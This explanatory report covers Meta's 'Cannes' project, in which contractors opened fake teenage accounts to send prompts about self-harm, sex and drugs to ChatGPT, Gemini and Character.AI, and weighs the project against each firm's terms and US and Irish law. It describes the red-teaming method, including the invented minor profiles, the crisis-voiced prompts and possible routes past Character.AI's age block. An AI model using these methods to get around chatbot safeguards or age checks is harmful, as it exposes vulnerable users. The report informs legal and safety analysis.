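# Meta Contractors' Fake Teen Accounts on Rival Chatbots: Ethics and Terms of Service

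## The project and how it came to light

Hundreds of Meta contractors posed as minors to test other companies' AI chatbots in a project that Meta internally called Cannes. They opened accounts under invented identities, sent the chatbots messages about suicide, eating disorders, sex and drugs, and copied the answers into spreadsheets. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI without the companies' knowledge. The magazine WIRED revealed the project on June 29, 2026, according to *« Benchmarks de sécurité de l'IA »*, an article on the French technology site Numerama (Baba Aissa, 2026). Meta did not deny the work and called it standard industry practice.

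### The companies involved

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also makes a chatbot called Meta AI. People aged 13 and over can use it as a separate app or inside Meta's other products. On August 28, 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. Its testing had found that the chatbot readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. Meta's contractors were raising similar subjects with rival chatbots in the same period.

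The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* cites an internal document showing that Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbot to hold romantic and sexualized conversations with minors. Meta later closed its AI characters to teenagers. The Decoder suggests that wider worries about teenagers and chatbots drove the Cannes testing, which is plausible but is the outlet's own inference. The Common Sense verdict can hardly have prompted a large round of testing that finished in the same month, and the US Federal Trade Commission did not open its inquiry into AI and child safety, which covers Meta, OpenAI and Google among others, until September 2025. Either could have influenced the work that continued afterwards.

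Covalen, an outsourcing company in Dublin, ran Cannes for Meta. It is owned by the multinational CPL Resources, according to The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike*. Covalen's staff moderate content for Meta and do annotation, which means labelling and rating material used to train or check AI models. ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes Meta as Covalen's major client.

That dependence became visible in the spring of 2026. The Journal reported that Covalen told workers at a meeting on April 27 that 720 roles were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation. Eurofound (2026), a European Union agency that tracks large job cuts, attributes the restructuring to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers for content moderation. Neither source connects the cuts to Cannes, which was last known to be active six days before the meeting, and the timing does not show whether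 the project ended or why.

ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose assistants that answer questions on almost any subject, while Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, many of them created by other users. It has had a large young audience. According to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026), state attorneys general say the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company settled multiple such lawsuits in 2026.

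Character.AI is being sold. On October 12, it announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure under which a company can keep operating while a court supervises its sale. On December 2, it named the winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had offered more than $32 million. The sale still needs the court's approval, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the data attached to them. If any of the contractors' fake teen accounts still exist there, they should not transfer either.

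### Contracts, safeguards and kinds of testing

Anyone who opens an account with a chatbot accepts its terms of service, the contract between the user and the company. The terms normally also require users to follow a usage policy, which lists what they may and may not do with the product.

Safeguards, the technical side of the same effort, are the training, filters and account rules that make a chatbot refuse a harmful request or direct the user toward help. Since late 2025, for example, Character.AI has barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. A rule like that depends on the age that the company has on record for a user, or infers. A tester cannot see how it works from an ordinary adult account, even by writing in a child's voice, so they might want a dummy account, which is opened under an invented identity and, in this case, with a minor's birth date.

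The dispute over Cannes involves two terms for testing, benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking means giving several systems the same prompts (the messages a user sends) and comparing their answers. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. An internal Covalen document described Cannes as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking", but the project's instructions called for prompts that would draw out replies the chatbots' safety systems ought to refuse, which is red teaming by any usual definition. The two often overlap, since a tester can give several systems the same hostile prompts and compare how often each one fails. But their results need to be interpreted differently, because a benchmark's value depends on its selection of prompts, while a long list of failures from a red team may show little more than the testers' skill at provoking them.

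### How the contractors worked

Each contractor invented a minor with a name and birth date, set up an email address and opened an account with one of the chatbots. The addresses came from Gmail and Outlook, according to ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors, discuss drugs and sex* (2026), so some contractors may have used a Gmail address to test Google's own chatbot. WIRED saw a spreadsheet that listed the invented profiles with their names, email addresses, passwords and birth dates.

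The contractor sent text and image prompts from the new account. Ticong's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (2026) lists pictures of pills, knives and nooses, along with medical imagery. *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, adds that the medical pictures included diagrams of gynecological surgery. Contractors wrote in French, Spanish and other languages as well as English, according to 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), an opinionated Chinese commentary.

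The last step was clerical: the contractor copied the chatbot's reply into a spreadsheet for later review.

Many of the prompts were written as if by a child or teenager in crisis. In one, a 13-year-old was pregnant by an adult neighbor and wanted to end the pregnancy. In another, a classmate was threatening a fifth-grader with a gun, and in a third, a girl wanted to hide her bulimia from her parents. Other prompts were much less serious, such as a joke about a video-game player who would not put the game down for a girlfriend. Former contractors still described the work as alarming.

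Replies to these prompts would be hard to score. A flat refusal is the right answer to a teenager who wants to buy drugs, but a bad one for a child with a gun in front of them, who needs to be directed immediately to an adult or the emergency services. The pregnant 13-year-old is harder still, because the chatbot has to deal with a medical question, a probable crime and a frightened child in one reply, and reasonable people would disagree about what the best reply contains. Counting refusals would therefore be a poor measure of how well a chatbot protects minors. Meta or Covalen would have needed some rule for telling good answers from bad ones in each type of case, and the published accounts of Cannes do not describe one.

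### The reported figures

Contractors put more than 45,000 prompts to the rival chatbots in a single round of testing that finished in August 2025. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* and most other accounts of WIRED's findings include this figure, which does not cover the whole project. It is also unclear whether a prompt sent to all three chatbots counts once or three times, so the number of distinct prompts the contractors wrote could be much smaller.

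Cannes was still active on April 21, 2026, close to eight months after the August round ended. The project ran for at least that long plus the length of the round itself, but the reports don't give a start date.

The most detailed figures come from one spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts that WIRED reviewed. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more were about eating disorders. At least 239, or about 6% of the total, involved sex or romance. The rest included prompts about drugs, profanity and racial slurs.

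The reporting doesn't support applying the 6% share of sexual or romantic prompts to the August round, because none of the accounts places the spreadsheet within that round. Its 3,748 prompts might come from another month, or from a batch that Covalen had built around particular subjects. "At least 239" is also a minimum, and "hundreds" is too vague to convert into a percentage. The spreadsheet does show that prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and sex were a regular part of the work, rather than something a few contractors improvised.

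### What the evidence shows

According to 凤凰网科技, WIRED based its account on internal documents and five people familiar with the project. The documents include the project's instructions, the spreadsheet of prompts, the list of invented profiles and the Covalen text that called the work benchmarking. The instructions show what the organizers wanted and the spreadsheet shows what contractors did, so the evidence for the basic facts is good and does not rest on the memory of unhappy workers. Meta's response strengthens it, because the company defended the practice and did not dispute that it had taken place. Covalen did not respond to a request for comment.

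The evidence is much thinner on how the chatbots behaved. The accounts of WIRED's reporting describe only one refusal. ThePrint reports that a chatbot, which it does not name, declined to help when a contractor posing as a high school student asked where to get cocaine. One refusal out of thousands of exchanges is not enough to judge any of the three products or rank them. Google said its own checks had shown Gemini responding in line with its policies, but it is an interested party and gave no figures. Meta or Covalen presumably has the full set of replies, but neither has published this unusually large body of evidence on how leading chatbots treat users who appear to be children.

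The August 2025 round took place before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, and Cannes continued for months afterwards. From late 2025, an account with a minor's birth date should not have had access to open-ended chat on Character.AI. It is unclear from the reporting whether contractors dropped the platform, used the features still open to minors or found another way to continue. Results from before the change would describe a product that minors can no longer use in the same form.

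The documents, as reported, describe contractors copying chatbot replies into spreadsheets. They do not mention anyone posting those replies publicly to embarrass a competitor, so they do not support 爱范儿's suggestion that Meta's contractors were behind the bizarre chatbot exchanges seen on social media, which most people took for pranks.

The documents that WIRED reviewed also do not show what Meta did with the replies, as The Decoder notes. Covalen said the project delivered "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", but this does not specify who used the data or how. Ticong lists several possibilities. Meta might have trained its own models on its rivals' answers, or it might have studied those answers to compare safety behavior, shape its internal rules or check compliance. Meta's spokesperson denied the first, saying that the company does not use competitor benchmarking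 to train its models. At least one former contractor suspected that the project was a quiet way of taking data from rivals for Meta's own systems. Neither the denial nor the suspicion is supported by documents.

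## What OpenAI, Google and Character.AI forbid, and how each responded

To open their accounts, the contractors had to accept each company's terms of service. The false registrations broke OpenAI's and Google's terms. Most of the prompts probably broke Google's terms too, and from October 29, 2025, they also fell under an OpenAI rule that explicitly bans unsolicited safety testing. The case against the contractors is weaker under Character.AI's known rules, which don't mention testing, but Character.AI was the only company to say outright that they had violated its terms. Copying the replies into a spreadsheet was mostly within the rules.

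None of the three companies authorised the project, according to The Next Web, and none appears to have taken public action over it since.

### OpenAI's terms of use

OpenAI has one set of terms for residents of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK, and another for everyone else. Covalen ran Cannes from Dublin, so the *Europe Terms of Use* probably governed many of the accounts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply elsewhere, contain the same core clauses.

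Users must be at least 13, or older if their country sets a higher age for consent, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission. These rules concern a user's real age, so adult contractors who posed as teenagers did not break the minimum-age clause, whatever birth date they entered.

The contractors broke OpenAI's registration clause by giving invented names and birth dates. The clause requires "accurate and complete information" from anyone opening an account, with no exception for research or testing. OpenAI also forbids users to share their login details or let anyone else use their account. If several contractors could log in with the passwords in the spreadsheet of invented profiles, they committed a separate breach, but it is unclear who had access to the spreadsheet.

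Anyone who uses ChatGPT on behalf of another person or organisation must have the authority to accept the terms for them. That clause is hard to reconcile with an account registered to a child. Under it, the party to the contract could arguably be the contractor, Covalen or Meta. Paid testing was not itself a breach, since the European terms include an addendum for commercial users.

OpenAI's terms also forbid users from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" and from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. Meta AI is a competitor, so training it on the replies would have been a clear breach, though Meta denies doing so. Keeping the replies was not a breach, because OpenAI assigns ownership of the output to the user and its ban on extracting output covers automatic or programmatic methods, not copying text by hand.

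### Which usage policy applied

OpenAI's usage policy is part of the European terms, and the company has changed it twice since the August 2025 round. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists an update on January 29, 2025, and no other until October 29, so the January version was in force throughout August.

Press accounts of Cannes cite OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing". That phrase appears in the October 29 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), but it may not have been in the January version. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how OpenAI sorted its prohibitions into three lists in January 2024: one universal, one for developers and one for its store for custom chatbots. The January 2025 update clarified the universal list, and the October update replaced all three with a single set of rules for every product.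 Such a large rewrite could easily have introduced a new prohibition, so it is uncertain whether the August round broke a rule against unsolicited testing.

OpenAI's general terms of use fill part of the gap. The version that took effect on December 11, 2024, was probably still current the following August, and it prohibited bypassing safety measures and using output to build competing models. But a ban on bypassing safeguards is narrower than a ban on testing them. If ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to a plain question from someone posing as a frightened child, its safeguards have failed without being bypassed. Entering a birth date that makes the user 13 should also trigger stricter protections than an adult would get, whereas a bypass usually means weakening protections.

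OpenAI would have a better argument about prompts designed to elicit a forbidden reply, which the project's instructions did call for. But it would need to look at individual prompts, and some were as harmless as the one about the video-game player.

The October wording removes most of this difficulty. OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing", but any reasonable definition would probably include Cannes. The policy also keeps a separate ban on "circumventing our safeguards", so OpenAI evidently treats testing as a breach even when the tester bypasses nothing. Cannes was still active almost six months after the explicit ban on testing took effect.

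Some other items in the October policy look relevant at first but fit less well:

- OpenAI bans "impersonation", but it does so in a passage about using its products to manipulate or deceive people. The contractors deceived OpenAI about who they were. They were not using ChatGPT to deceive anyone else.
- It bans exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content. The only minors in Cannes were invented.
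- It bans "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". This might cover some of the prompts about sex or romance, depending on what the contractor wrote. A pretend teenager's question about contraception is not roleplay, while a romantic scene with the chatbot would be.

### The November 2026 revision

The current policy took effect on November 20, 2026, long after the last known activity on Cannes. Under OpenAI's European terms, changes are not retroactive, so the new wording cannot be used to judge whether the contractors broke the rules. It does show how OpenAI would treat a similar project now.

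OpenAI's bans on testing and circumvention remain, and it has added a detailed section on training. Users may not use its models' output as training material for substitutes for its products, including as labels, scores or rankings. The rule applies whether users do the work themselves, do it for another party or have someone do it for them. It also covers output from an evaluation that is later used in training. An outsourced project whose results ended up in a rival's training data would therefore be covered, even if its original purpose was evaluation.

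OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the new section as a clarification of "existing restrictions", and nothing in OpenAI's summary or changelog connects it with Cannes. The section may not be a response to Meta, since many other companies have reasons to train on ChatGPT's answers.

The same section expressly permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", which seems to conflict with the ban on unsolicited safety testing. The most natural reading is that a rival may measure how well ChatGPT writes code or answers exam questions but needs an invitation to test its safety. Covalen's description of Cannes as safety benchmarking would fall under both the permission and the ban. OpenAI's reading that the ban applies would probably prevail, since the specific ban would mean nothing if testers could avoid it by calling their work benchmarking.

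OpenAI now also says it can grant particular partners exceptions to its restrictions after considering the proposed use and the safeguards around it. The October 2025 policy contained no such general procedure, although nothing in it stopped Meta from asking for an exception.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI said it was looking into the issue and declined to comment further. In the five months since, it does not appear to have announced a result or brought a claim against Meta. It may have closed the dummy accounts without saying so. Its European terms allow it to enforce a provision even after a delay, so its silence does not mean it has accepted the testing.

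In August 2026, after the contractors' tests, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats, according to a CTV report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). No evidence links the launch to Cannes, but the contractors' results now apply to an older version of the product.

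Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported in October that Common Sense Media had tested the new ChatGPT for Teens and found that the promised protections weren't working as described. OpenAI's ban has no exception for nonprofits, so if the company did not invite that testing, the testing fell under the same clause as Meta's. This is one reason people disagree about whether such bans are desirable.

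### Google's rules

Google's clauses on fake accounts, hostile prompts and use of AI output are easier to date. The wording is the same in the European *Terms of Service* (2024), which took effect on May 22, 2024, and the American *Terms of Service* (2026), dated July 30, 2026, so it very probably applied throughout Cannes.

The terms refer to the age at which a person may manage their own Google Account rather than setting a single minimum age. Anyone younger needs a parent's or guardian's permission. As with OpenAI, this does not stop an adult.

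Google lists "creating fake accounts" among the fraudulent or deceptive ways of using its services. It separately prohibits "hiding or misrepresenting who you are in order to violate these terms", which applies only when the false identity serves another breach. The rule on fake accounts has no such condition, although Google might have to show that the account was deceptive as well as fictitious. An account that presents an adult employee of a rival's contractor as a 13-year-old would easily meet that test.

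This clause applies beyond Gemini. Some contractors reportedly used Gmail accounts in the names of invented children, and these count as fake Google accounts. A contractor who opened one to sign up for ChatGPT would have broken Google's terms even without using Gemini.

Google prohibits "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection", except within its own safety and bug testing programs. Jailbreaking means getting a model to abandon its safeguards, and prompt injection means slipping instructions into material that the model processes. Google does not define adversarial prompting here, but the term is the broadest of the three and normally means writing prompts meant to make a model fail. The Cannes instructions asked for such prompts, so most of the work falls under the ban. The exception does not apply because Google had not approved the work.

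Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, dated December 17, 2024, forbids generating content that facilitates self-harm or the circumvention of safety filters, such as by manipulating the model to contravene Google's policies. It also forbids impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" in order to deceive. The impersonation rule is a poor fit for an invented 13-year-old, since no real person is being impersonated.

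Meta's best argument under this policy would be that its testing qualifies for an exception. Google says it may make exceptions for reasons such as education or science, or where the public benefit is substantial enough to outweigh the harm. Finding out how a popular chatbot treats children in crisis could qualify. But nobody had asked Google, which decides on exceptions, and the public benefit is hard to see while the results remain unpublished. An exception to this policy also might not lift the ban on adversarial prompting in the main terms.

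Google's rule on outputs is broader than OpenAI's because it bars using AI-generated content from its services to develop "machine learning models or related AI technology", whether or not the result competes with Gemini. A safety filter, or a tool that scores chatbot replies, might well count as related technology. Meta's denial covers training its AI models, so it would not settle that question. Its spokesperson also defended benchmarking as part of how companies "refine and improve their systems", which is close to the use Google restricts.

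### Google's response

Google said it had not approved the testing and did not know its purpose. Published accounts differ on whether the contractors broke Google's rules. The Next Web writes that all three companies' terms bar this kind of testing, and cites Google's ban on getting around its safety filters. The Decoder reports that a Google spokesperson could not determine from the available information whether the tests had violated the company's terms.

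The Next Web's reading of the rules is compatible with Google's response, because Google was commenting on facts it had only partly seen. Based on the text of the rules alone, The Next Web is right about Google, though the clauses on fake accounts and adversarial prompting support its case better than the clause it cites. Google's caution is still understandable, because a real teenager could send many of the same messages without breaking any rule. To establish a breach, Google would have to know which accounts were fake and what the people using them were trying to do.

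It is also unclear what Google checked before it said that Gemini had responded in line with its policies. To look up the contractors' actual conversations, Google would have had to identify their accounts, and it should then have been able to say more about a breach. It seems more likely that Google reran some of the reported prompts. If so, it tested Gemini as it was in the summer of 2026, and the result is weak evidence of how Gemini answered the contractors in August 2025.

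It is also unclear whether Google noticed anything at the time. According to a help page, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse, including attempts to get around safety protections. It notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders. None of the reports on Cannes mentions a contractor receiving such a notice. If Google sent none, that was not necessarily a failure, because a system that treated a child's message about self-harm as an offence would punish users who need help.

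Losing a fake account is also a weak penalty. As with OpenAI, there is no sign that Google has gone further, though its terms allow it to act later.

### Character.AI's rules

Character.AI's position is harder to pin down, because descriptions of its terms don't agree with one another.

Character.AI bars anyone under 13, or under 16 in the European Economic Area and the UK, according to a passage from its privacy policy archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Hwb, the Welsh government's education platform, also gives 16 as the minimum. A contractor in Dublin who registered as 13 was therefore claiming to be someone Character.AI excludes, whereas a 13-year-old may be a legitimate user at OpenAI.

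It is unclear whether inventing a child breaks Character.AI's rule on personas, because two sources describe the rule differently. Ticong writes that Character.AI prohibits misrepresented personas and the evasion of technical measures. Terms.Law, which reviews online contracts, describes a narrower rule against appropriating a real person's name, likeness or persona without permission. A contractor who made up a teenager would not have broken the narrower rule, since no real person's identity was used. The two sources may be describing different clauses.

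The claim that all three companies bar "this kind of testing" is weakest for Character.AI. The Next Web bases its statement about the company on a ban on harmful, exploitative and illegal content, which applies to what people write or generate, whether or not they are testing. Sexual prompts in a minor's voice could easily break that rule, but a message from a child asking how to get away from a classmate with a gun would not. The accounts of Cannes also don't attribute to Character.AI a rule against using replies to build competing models.

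Character.AI introduced new terms on August 27, 2025, according to TechIssuesToday. Contractors finished the large round that month, so much or all of it probably took place under the previous terms. Public discussion of the change centred on data collection, and it is unclear whether the rules on users' conduct also changed.

### The closure of open-ended chat to minors

Before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, it gave them a different AI model and restricted the kinds of characters and conversations available to them, Deccan Herald reported. When it closed the chat in late 2025, the company also changed how it checks users' ages. It built its own age-checking model and said it would use software from Persona, an identity-verification company.

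Character.AI was under heavy pressure at the time. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* mentions the US Federal Trade Commission's demands for information, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, and a new California law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are artificial and prompt minors to take breaks. The company still allows teenagers to use its service, but a clause that ConductAtlas was tracking in July 2026, *Under-18 narrower Character set restriction*, limits which characters they can use.

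In August 2025, a contractor using a dummy account with a minor's birth date could see how the restricted service answered a child in crisis. By 2026, because of the closure, the same account would mainly have shown whether the block on open-ended chat worked. A tester can check that in a few attempts and has little need for thousands of prompts.

If contractors were still holding open-ended conversations on Character.AI in 2026, the company must have been treating them as adults. They could have registered honestly, with their true birth dates, and then written like children to test whether the company's age detection would flag them. But a contractor who registered as a minor and then deliberately got past the block would have been evading a technical measure, which Ticong says the terms prohibit. That would be a more definite breach than anything known about the August round, but there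 is no evidence that it happened.

### Character.AI's response

Character.AI gave the firmest response of the three. According to 爱范儿, it said it had not authorised the testing and that the conduct violated its terms of service and policies. None of the reports specifies which clause it meant.

Character.AI's spokesperson added that the conduct violated "the characters and worlds our community has created". OpenAI and Google could not make this complaint. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, and the contractors may have drawn those characters into conversations about suicide or sex that their creators never intended. The complaint is fair, but it sounds more like an appeal on behalf of users than a contract claim. The company does not appear to have pursued it, and by October it was in bankruptcy.

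### One exchange under three rulebooks

Suppose an adult contractor in Dublin registers as a 13-year-old in August 2025, sends a message in the voice of a child in crisis, and copies the reply by hand into a spreadsheet. The message contains no trick, but the contractor hopes for an answer the chatbot should not give. The table adds two ways someone might later use the reply.

| Step | OpenAI | Google | Character.AI |
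|---|---|---|---|
| Registers as 13 | **Breach** of the rule on accurate registration | **Breach** of the rule on fake accounts | **Doubtful.** The persona rule may protect only real people, and a 13-year-old in Ireland is too young for an account |
| Sends the message | **Doubtful.** A plain question may not bypass any safeguard | **Probable breach** of the rule on adversarial prompting | **Doubtful.** Depends on whether the content is harmful or exploitative |
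| Copies the reply by hand | **Allowed.** The user owns the output | **Allowed.** Google does not claim ownership of the output | **Probably allowed.** No known rule against it |
| Compares it with other chatbots' replies | **Allowed**, if the comparison does not feed a competing model | **Doubtful** if it helps to develop "related AI technology" | **Probably allowed.** No known rule against it |
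| Trains a rival chatbot on it | **Breach** of the rule on competing models | **Breach** of the rule on developing AI models | **Unclear** |

By April 2026, two entries in the second row would be different. Sending the message to ChatGPT would be a breach, because the ban on unsolicited safety testing had taken effect. On Character.AI, an account with that birth date should not have been able to send it in an open-ended chat.

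Entering a false birth date is the clearest breach. The messages that former contractors found alarming are harder to object to under OpenAI's August 2025 rules. Under OpenAI's and Google's rules, testers can check the protections that depend on a user's age without a false account only if they get the company's cooperation or put a real child in front of the chatbot.

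## Whether the testing broke the law

The contractors very probably breached contracts, but that is not a crime, and the rival companies would struggle to show that it cost them much. A claim of unauthorised computer access looks weak on the known facts. Two lawyers who saw examples of the material did not think it was illegal. However, the project routinely saved every reply, which could have put workers at real risk if a chatbot had produced something worse.

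### Who the contracts bind

A contractor who accepted ChatGPT's terms under an invented name still made a contract, and could hardly escape it by citing the false age. But individual contractors are poor targets for a lawsuit because they have little money, they were following instructions, and a company would first have to work out who was behind each account. Meta is the obvious defendant, though a company suing it would have difficulty connecting Meta to agreements that the contractors accepted.

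The closest precedent is a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, which used LinkedIn profiles to sell companies analysis of their own employees. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022), hiQ hired freelancers to check profiles by hand while logged in. When LinkedIn discovered the freelancers, they opened false accounts to avoid detection.

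LinkedIn sued hiQ, not the freelancers, and in November 2022 it won part of its contract claim on summary judgment, without a trial. *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, an article from another law firm, Farella Braun + Martel, explains that this ruling covered only one part of hiQ's data collection, the hiring of contractors to create fake accounts. That practice closely resembles Cannes, and a company that pays people to open fake accounts can evidently be liable for them.

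hiQ had itself accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, but it is unclear whether Meta, as a company, has accepted the terms of all three chatbots. If it hasn't, a rival could argue that the contractors acted as agents for Covalen and Meta. A company is generally bound by contracts that its agents make with its authority, even if the other side doesn't know the company is involved. The rival would need to know who wrote the project's instructions and what Meta had approved, which it could probably learn only by suing.

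A rival chatbot company could also accuse Meta of inducing the contractors to break their contracts, a claim that does not require Meta to be a party to them. In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), federal judge Charles Breyer wrote that California law requires a valid contract, a defendant who knew of it and meant to cause a breach, an actual breach, wrongful conduct that caused it, and damage. X, formerly Twitter, failed this test because the nonprofit it sued had borrowed someone else's login to a data service and had not pushed that service into doing anything. Cannes fits the test better because its workers were paid to do what broke the rules.

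Meta could hardly claim not to know about such rules, because it has sued to enforce its own. It accused Bright Data, a data-collection company, of breaking Facebook's and Instagram's terms by scraping the sites (extracting their data with software). Bright Data had accepted those terms when it opened corporate accounts on both sites, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities*. Judge Edward Chen, who had also decided the LinkedIn case, nevertheless ruled against Meta in January 2024. Meta had to show that Bright Data had scraped while logged in but lacked adequate evidence, Courthouse News reported.

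According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, the court reasoned that someone who has an account but collects public data without using the account is in the same position as any other visitor. Walker writes in *Bright Data v Meta 2026* that Meta dropped its remaining claim, for interference with contract, and gave up its right to appeal, so the ruling stands, though a single trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

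The case Meta lost would not help it, because the contractors registered accounts and used the chatbots through them, and those accounts were central to the testing.

### What a rival could recover

Proving a breach would be much easier than proving a loss, as X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) shows. CCDH, which studies hate speech and disinformation, opened a Twitter account in 2019 and later used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and then reinstated. After CCDH published a critical report in February 2023, some advertisers paused their spending. X sued for breach of its rule against scraping and claimed at least tens of millions of dollars in lost revenue.

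Breyer threw out the contract claim without deciding whether CCDH had broken the rule. Damages for breach of contract have to be foreseeable when the parties make the contract, and in 2019 CCDH could not have foreseen that Elon Musk would buy Twitter and let banned users back. He also held that the First Amendment barred the claim, because the whole loss came from advertisers' reactions to what CCDH had published. X admitted that it had not alleged any loss it would have suffered if CCDH had collected the posts and told nobody.

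As far as anyone knows, Meta did little more than collect the material and keep it private. A rival therefore can't claim that it lost customers or advertisers because of Meta's results. The public learned about Cannes from WIRED, and the story was at least as embarrassing for Meta as for the companies it tested.

In other respects, Meta would be worse off than CCDH:

- CCDH had opened its account years before the research that X complained about. Cannes contractors opened theirs in order to test the chatbots, so the consequences were easier to foresee.
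- CCDH's report explained what it had collected and how, and the judge saw little for X to investigate. The Cannes testing was secret, and the companies would have had to look for the accounts themselves.
- CCDH's scraping was small and noncommercial. Cannes ran to tens of thousands of prompts and served one of the tested companies' competitors.

The judge also discussed earlier cases about false identities, including one in which anti-abortion activists infiltrated Planned Parenthood conferences and clinics and secretly recorded people there. An appeals court allowed Planned Parenthood to recover the costs of dealing with the infiltration and improving its security, because it would probably have incurred them even if the activists had never published a video. OpenAI or Google could make a similar claim for the time its staff spent tracing dummy accounts.

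That would probably be a modest sum. Breyer rejected the idea that a company can charge a user for preventing future breaches every time the user breaks a rule. The cost of answering the prompts is even smaller. At a generous estimate of ten cents per reply, 45,000 replies would cost the three companies a total of $4,500.

A rival might value an injunction, a court order that could require Meta to close any remaining accounts and delete the replies, more than money. The order would matter most to a company that doubts Meta's assurance that it does not train its models on competitor benchmarking. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ ended in a permanent injunction and an agreed judgment of $500,000, a sum that would be trivial for Meta.

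X has appealed, which could change this picture. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard arguments on September 30, 2026, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, a page from the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that supports CCDH. The court had not ruled by early December. The judges seemed sceptical of X's position, and one questioned its claim for contract damages, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. If the court upholds the dismissal because it rejects that damages claim, companies across the region will find it harder to win large awards for breaches of their terms.

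The Knight Institute and other civil-liberties groups want courts to refuse to enforce terms of service against public-interest research. EFF, a digital-rights group that joined the Knight Institute's brief, argues that X's ban on scraping should be void when X uses it against CCDH. Breyer did not decide the point. Even if the argument succeeds, Meta would have trouble using it, because research that a company keeps to itself does little for the public. Meta would have the same problem with California's procedure for quickly dismissing lawsuits that target speech on public issues. CCDH could use that procedure because it had gathered data to publish.

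The rivals still have time to sue. California generally allows four years for a claim on a written contract and Ireland allows six, so they can sue over the August 2025 round until at least 2029. A bankrupt company now holds any claim belonging to Character.AI, and it is unclear whether its creditors would think the claim worth pursuing.

### If the workers were in Ireland

California law may not apply to many of the accounts. Covalen managed the project from Dublin, and under European Union rules the law that the parties chose in a contract normally governs it. Consumers keep certain protections from their home country whatever the contract says, but the contractors might not have those protections, because someone who opens an account for paid work is not usually acting as a consumer. The governing law could also differ between chatbots, since each of the three companies wrote its own terms.

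The choice of law would probably have only a limited effect on damages. Irish courts also limit contract damages to foreseeable losses, under a rule from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case that Breyer cites in describing California law. The main difference is that in Ireland a company that proves a breach but no loss can still win, although it receives only a token sum. In Breyer's court, failing to allege recoverable damage was enough to end the claim.

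American companies bring disputes over online research to Ireland. X sued Media Matters, an American media watchdog, in three jurisdictions, including Ireland, over a report about advertising placed next to extremist posts. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, Media Matters fought the Irish case for more than a year before asking a court in California to enforce a clause in X's terms about where lawsuits must take place. It won an order against X's foreign lawsuits, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that order in December 2025. The court held that Media Matters had lost any right to rely on the clause by litigating in Ireland for so long without raising it, according to MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025). If a rival sued Meta or Covalen in Dublin, the company would need to object early if it wanted the case heard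 elsewhere.

### Unauthorised computer access

Breaking a contract is much more serious if it also counts as hacking. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984, mainly to deal with hackers. The Act makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically any machine connected to the internet, and victims can also sue under it.

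It is hard to say whether a company's terms of service determine what is authorised. If they do, anyone who lies on a sign-up form could be committing a federal crime.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under the Act, that depends on whether someone may enter a particular part of a computer system, not on why they do so.

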